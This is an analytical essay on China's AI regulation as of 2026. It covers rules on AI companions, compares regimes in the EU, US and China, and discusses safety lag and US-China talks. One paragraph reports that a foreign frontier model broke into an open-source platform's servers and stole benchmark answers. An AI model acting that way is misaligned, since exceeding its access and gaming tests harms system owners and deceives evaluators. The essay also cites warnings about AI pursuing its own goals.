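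A provider must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This assessment covers how long people use the service, how old they are and what the provider does in an emergency, while the one for ordinary chatbots is mostly about content. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it.

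The fines are small. Where other laws set no penalty, officials start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, officials can shut down the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan ($1,500 to $15,000). If someone's life or health is harmed, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. These amounts support Zhang's view that Beijing does not want to hurt its AI firms. But the agencies deleted the same 10,000 to 100,000 yuan fine from the generative AI rules in 2023, and this time they included it and added the higher one.

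The large platforms closed some features without waiting to see how officials would use these powers. Song and Wen (2026), in *New Rules on Human-like AI Take Effect*, report that on 15 July, the day the rules came into force, Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen closed the feature that let users create their own AI characters. Tencent's Yuanbao had withdrawn a similar feature on 30 June. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told them that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. It was unclear exactly when a conversation became a sustained emotional interaction, so companies preferred to withdraw the features altogether.

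This contradicts the idea that China's AI rules place little real burden on companies outside political content, but it is also some of the best evidence for Zhang's theory of law as a signal. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can easily afford a $30,000 fine, so the fine cannot explain why all three withdrew a feature before officials had punished anyone under the new rules. They may have read the rules as a sign that Beijing now cared about emotional dependence. Ordinary fear of sanctions may also have played a part, since officials can close a service and the companies need good relations with the CAC for all their other products. The feature also didn't matter much to their business. Doubao had started charging for some functions in late June, with an emphasis on office work.

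The rules also bear on Zhang's prediction that leniency would last until something went badly wrong. In June 2025, Chinese media reported that a chat app had drawn a ten-year-old girl into sexual conversations and encouraged her to cut herself. The CAC published its draft six months later. That is a fairly short lag, although a 2024 lawsuit against the American company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy had already given warning. The timing cannot show whether Zhang or Singer and Sheehan explain the cycle better, because the scandal and the return of official confidence after DeepSeek's success both came in 2025.

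Other rules arrived at about the same time. The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists new measures on ethics reviews, a set of standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans, all within a few weeks. It sees a shift from general principles to specific risks. The ethics measures could narrow the gap that worried Zhang. According to Latham & Watkins, they apply to organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks, and some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health need a review by outside experts. Latham & Watkins's description mentions no exemption for research that provides no services to the public.

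However, Beijing still promotes the industry. The companion rules repeat the call for "tolerant and prudent" supervision, and Guo (2026), in *New Rules on Human-like AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, notes that they encourage companies to develop companions for older people and to test products in a supervised "sandbox". The signals Zhang looks for in the wording of Chinese laws are mixed here. She took the addition of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the Interim Measures as a sign of the science ministry's influence. The draft companion rules also cited that law, but the final rules do not, and the science ministry did not sign them. The state's economic planner did sign, and was again listed second.

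Companion products are still reaching the market. One of the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October 2026 was a companion service. Legal Daily's *How "Mechanical Companions" Can Pass the Ethics Test* (2026) describes a life-size humanoid robot with more than 13,000 orders before its June launch event ended. A law professor told the newspaper that such robots still needed more detailed standards, clearer liability rules and actual enforcement.

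## Comparison with Europe and the United States, and the case for cooperation on safety

Zhang grants that China's AI rules raised compliance costs for Chinese firms. She still calls the rules lenient because she thinks firms in Europe and the United States faced higher ones, and she expected the difference to help Chinese firms for a while.

### Three kinds of pressure on AI firms

Zhang expected the pressure on AI firms in Europe to come from legislation and from regulators eager to use it. Firms there already had to follow the EU's data protection law and its newer laws on digital services and markets. The AI Act, then nearly final, would add duties before launch and fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever was higher. Because nobody could enforce the AI Act yet, Zhang based her expectations on EU officials' reputation as committed rule-makers, whereas she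 judged China by what its regulators had done in six months.

The United States had no comprehensive AI law, and federal agencies had rarely acted against AI firms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to disclose their safety test results, but left unclear what would happen if a test revealed a danger. Zhang thought American firms had more to fear from private lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination. Under this threat, OpenAI agreed in July 2023 to pay the Associated Press for using its news in training, and other developers were negotiating similar deals.

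In Zhang's account, China did little of either outside content control. Besides statutes, she compares which products a rule covers, how often officials enforce it, how courts treat AI firms, and how much those firms have to fear from private lawsuits. Statutes alone would have made China look stricter than the United States, because China had binding AI rules and the United States had almost none.

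Zhang calls China's advantage short-term partly because firms that expand abroad must obey foreign rules. Many Chinese start-ups were already looking abroad, which she attributes to the weak economy and China's licensing requirement. The licensing explanation is in some tension with her view that licensing had not held the industry back, although she made that claim only about major companies. She also thought leniency could backfire at home, as in her argument about copyright for AI-generated pictures.

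*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes Manus, an AI company that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion. Chinese authorities barred the co-founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to withdraw the deal. A comparison limited to AI rules would leave out this intervention, which placed a heavy burden on an AI firm and had no obvious connection to content.

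### The ranking in late 2026

Europe now has the powers Zhang expected, though it has hesitated over some of them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

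American lawsuits have become more expensive for developers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement mostly reflects how Anthropic got the books. Other courts are still deciding how far fair use extends.

American legislation has changed considerably since Zhang's paper. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework by April 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), but several states have passed laws on the most advanced models. California requires developers of these models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require them to report incidents within 72 hours, and from 2028, Illinois will require annual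 independent audits.

The federal government has also moved closer to approving models before release. A contributor to ChinaFile's June 2026 discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* traces the change to Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. The Trump administration had opposed restrictions on developers, but it then issued an executive order on voluntary government oversight in the 30 days before a release. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh notes in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* (2026) that Washington has used export controls for the same purpose. In June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, which gives developers good reason to treat the voluntary process as compulsory.

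The ranking now depends on the product:

| Product | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software sold to companies | High-risk duties, which the Commission proposed to delay | State limits, for example in Illinois; discrimination suits | Exempt from the Interim Measures; general laws apply |
| Public chatbot | Duty to tell users that it is AI | State disclosure rules; private suits | Security assessment, filing and content control |
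| AI companion | Same duty to tell users | Youth safeguards in California; private suits | Detailed rules on minors, dependence and emergencies |
| Most advanced general-purpose models | Commission can evaluate, restrict and fine | State safety laws; federal pressure before release | No comparable regime for dangerous capabilities |

Zhang's ranking is most accurate for business software and the most advanced models, where China still requires the least. It is wrong for AI companions, because China's 2026 rules are stricter than most American states' requirements. Her view that Europe is stricter than the United States is also weaker than it was, since an American developer can now face a large settlement, several state laws and a federal order to withdraw a product.

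It is harder to tell whether leniency gave Chinese firms an advantage. ChinaFile's editors cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the view that American companies keep a narrow lead at the frontier, while Chinese firms may be ahead in industrial use. One would expect that pattern if China regulated business software lightly. But Chinese firms have large subsidies, a huge manufacturing sector to sell to and fewer advanced chips, and nobody has separated the effect of regulation from the effects of these factors.

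### Zhang's defence of the American patchwork

In 2024 Zhang described American litigation as a burden on firms, but by November 2025 she was defending the wider system it belongs to. Zhang (2025) argues in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* that the United States is decentralising AI regulation rather than abandoning it. By October 2025, legislators in 42 states had introduced 210 bills on private-sector AI, and an attempt to block state AI laws for ten years had failed in Congress.

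Zhang accepts that differing state rules cost more to follow, especially for small firms, but expects them to converge. In the full essay, which the Dhaka Courier reprinted, she points to car emissions and data privacy, where companies adopted California's rules nationwide because one standard was easier to follow than fifty. States also compete for investment, which discourages them from regulating too heavily. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill on advanced models, and the state later passed a narrower one on transparency. She adds that policymakers can see what works in one state before copying it in another.

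These benefits partly conflict. If every company follows California's rules everywhere, the other states no longer test different approaches, and a small firm in Texas has to pay to comply with California's rules. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that large companies can afford lawyers for every state but start-ups cannot, while their Chinese competitors have one national framework. The state laws on advanced models support Zhang's point about convergence, because they resemble one another. They also mostly apply to very large developers, so they do little harm to start-ups.

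Zhang argues that centralisation makes China's system fast but fragile, and she cites the pandemic, the tech crackdown and the property slump as examples of the damage done by Beijing's sudden policy swings. This is compatible with her 2024 article, which treated China's advantage as only short-term. But her contrast makes China look more uniform than it is. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Chinese control as decentralised in practice despite its centralised appearance, with regions competing for growth. *Techno-Federalism* (2025) likewise treats the relationship between central government, local government and the market as key to the AI race in both China and the United States.

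Zhang's argument depends more on the difference in who can object. An American state can legislate when the federal government does not, and a person harmed by a product can sue without anyone's permission. Chinese cities can compete over subsidies, but they have little reason to go against a national priority.

### How regulatory lag could lead to a disaster

Zhang's safety argument starts from the exemption for business software, internal use and research. Because of this exemption, the CAC may know little about a system that runs a factory or a model that a laboratory has not released. The security assessment for public-facing services also concentrates on content, so a chatbot could pass it and still help someone commit fraud or break into a computer network.

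Ethics review could have covered some of this, but when Zhang wrote, it was new and highly decentralised, and it relied on universities, research institutes and companies to police themselves. She cites the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Those models were about as capable as GPT-3.5, so the damage they could do was limited, but the finding suggested that developers did not yet test routinely.

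Competition also tempts firms to put safety last, and a national campaign to develop AI makes officials reluctant to raise objections. Local officials who see a problem have to report it up the same hierarchy that delayed bad news before the tech crackdown. Zhang warns that by the time top leaders understand the harm, it may be too late to reverse it. She expects them to act forcefully then. She cites Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis, the property crackdown and China's falling birth rate as precedents in which she thinks delay made the problem costly or extremely difficult to undo.

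Delay matters more for some harms than for others. Officials can stop an app from defrauding more people by shutting it down, but they cannot recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy. Chinese developers often publish weights, so a late discovery that one of these models was dangerous would closely fit Zhang's warning.

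The accidents that drew the most attention in 2026 happened outside China. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in the Guangming Daily in October that a foreign frontier model had broken into an open-source platform's servers in July and stolen the answers to a benchmark test. The incident suggests that this kind of accident may depend more on having the most capable models than on having the weakest rules. The lack of similar reports from China is not very reassuring, because if Zhang is right about how slowly bad news travels there, outsiders would hear little about an accident.

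### China's safety plans in 2026

Chinese officials have begun to describe the lag themselves. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported this under a line that said technological advances were outpacing existing laws. In the translation Hengesbaugh quotes, Chen wanted faster lawmaking on the "research, development, application, and supervision" of AI. Research and development matter most for Zhang's argument because the Interim Measures largely don't cover them.

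The Communist Party's leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, then issued guidance, which Yicai reported on 9 October. In it they told officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, similar to what Zhang found missing. But this instruction was one sentence in a document about economic growth, and the rest of the passage on AI was about spreading the technology through industry. A week later a State Council meeting called for risk assessments and different treatment for different sectors. Yicai's account of the meeting also gives far more space to computing power and industrial use than to safety.

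Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) describes separate guidelines on jobs, with 18 tasks that include early warning of job losses and a way to assess the employment risks of adopting AI. Courts and arbitrators have made the binding decisions on AI and jobs under ordinary labour law. A contributor to ChinaFile describes a Hangzhou company that argued AI could do much of an employee's work, offered him a lower-paid post and dismissed him when he refused. A court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. An arbitration commission in Beijing ruled similarly in another case because the employer had chosen to adopt AI.

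In November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. On 16 November an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. He adds that some may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it did not call for slowing down.

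None of these texts requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. They set priorities for officials or describe the party's concerns. The ethics measures of April 2026 and the rules on AI companions do create duties. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* is therefore right that China already has an extensive framework for AI risks. But that framework is weakest on the kind of accident *Qiushi* described.

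Zhang's theory implies that statements matter even without sanctions. A firm that reads party journals closely may start testing its models before any law requires it, just as investors reacted to a one-sentence notice about Alibaba. But the signals conflict. The October guidance praised growth at length and mentioned safety briefly, so a local official who followed its emphasis would keep promoting AI.

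A future law could be much more specific. ChinaFile describes three drafts by Chinese legal scholars. One, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would hold developers liable for inadequate safety testing and make firms pay at least twelve months' wages if they retaliated against whistleblowers. Beijing has not adopted any of the drafts. But scholars led by Zhang Xinbao drafted a version of the Personal Information Protection Law in 2019, and the law that passed two years later somewhat resembles it.

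### Chip controls and talks with the United States

Zhang argues that if Chinese institutions are likely to notice a danger late, other countries should help compensate for that delay. Because an accident in one country can harm others, she thinks some British politicians were wrong to treat cooperation with China as an ideological question when their government invited China to its 2023 AI safety summit. Above all, she wants the United States and China to work together to stop advanced AI systems from spreading.

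Zhang sees American chip controls as the main obstacle to cooperation on safety. After Washington tightened them in October 2023, Chinese companies such as Huawei developed substitutes for Nvidia's chips. She argues that as China becomes more self-sufficient, Washington knows less about Chinese AI and can do less about the risks. She therefore wants the United States to reconsider the controls. Her argument about knowledge is weaker than the one about influence, because selling chips to a laboratory reveals something about how much computing power it has but almost nothing about whether it tests its models.

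Sun describes a cycle that Zhang did not. When foreign chips are scarce, Chinese firms depend more on domestic ones, which local governments subsidise. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of computing costs for firms that use Chinese chips and 30 percent for firms that use others. Firms that rely on this support have more reason to follow the state's priorities. They also look for other ways to catch up, including training their models on the outputs of American ones. That leads Washington to demand tighter controls, and the cycle repeats. Sun concedes that this would stop if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models.

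Supporters of the controls want that kind of gap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is critical of the policy, describes their reasoning that the two countries were racing towards human-level AI and that Washington could slow China by limiting its access to chips. Sun agrees that the controls have raised Chinese costs, slowed some transfers of technology and preserved part of the American lead. Slowing China could also give American developers more time for safety work, provided they use it for that. But a Chinese model could cause an accident without being the most advanced in the world, so the controls do not remove the danger that concerns Zhang.

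The Trump administration has since relaxed the policy for a different reason. It allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, which Sun describes as using controls to set prices. Strict controls on other chips remained, but the two governments still started talking about AI. This counts against Zhang's view that the controls are a formidable obstacle, at least to starting talks.

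Critics doubt that talks will achieve much. ChinaFile's contributors report the argument that Beijing will use them mainly as cover to complain about export controls, and that neither side could easily verify the other's promises. The only previous round, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats China's wider AI diplomacy as a bid for advantage. But Biden and Xi did agree in late 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. One ChinaFile contributor suggests starting with something similarly narrow, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

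Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and Xue reports that the two sides held it in mid-September. On 14 September, though, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" after Anthropic's chief executive described AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. Lim (2026) concludes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal part in setting the standards. Xue proposes that countries recognise one another's safety evaluations. Standards bodies and research institutes would settle the technical questions, and governments would handle the most sensitive ones directly.

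The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.
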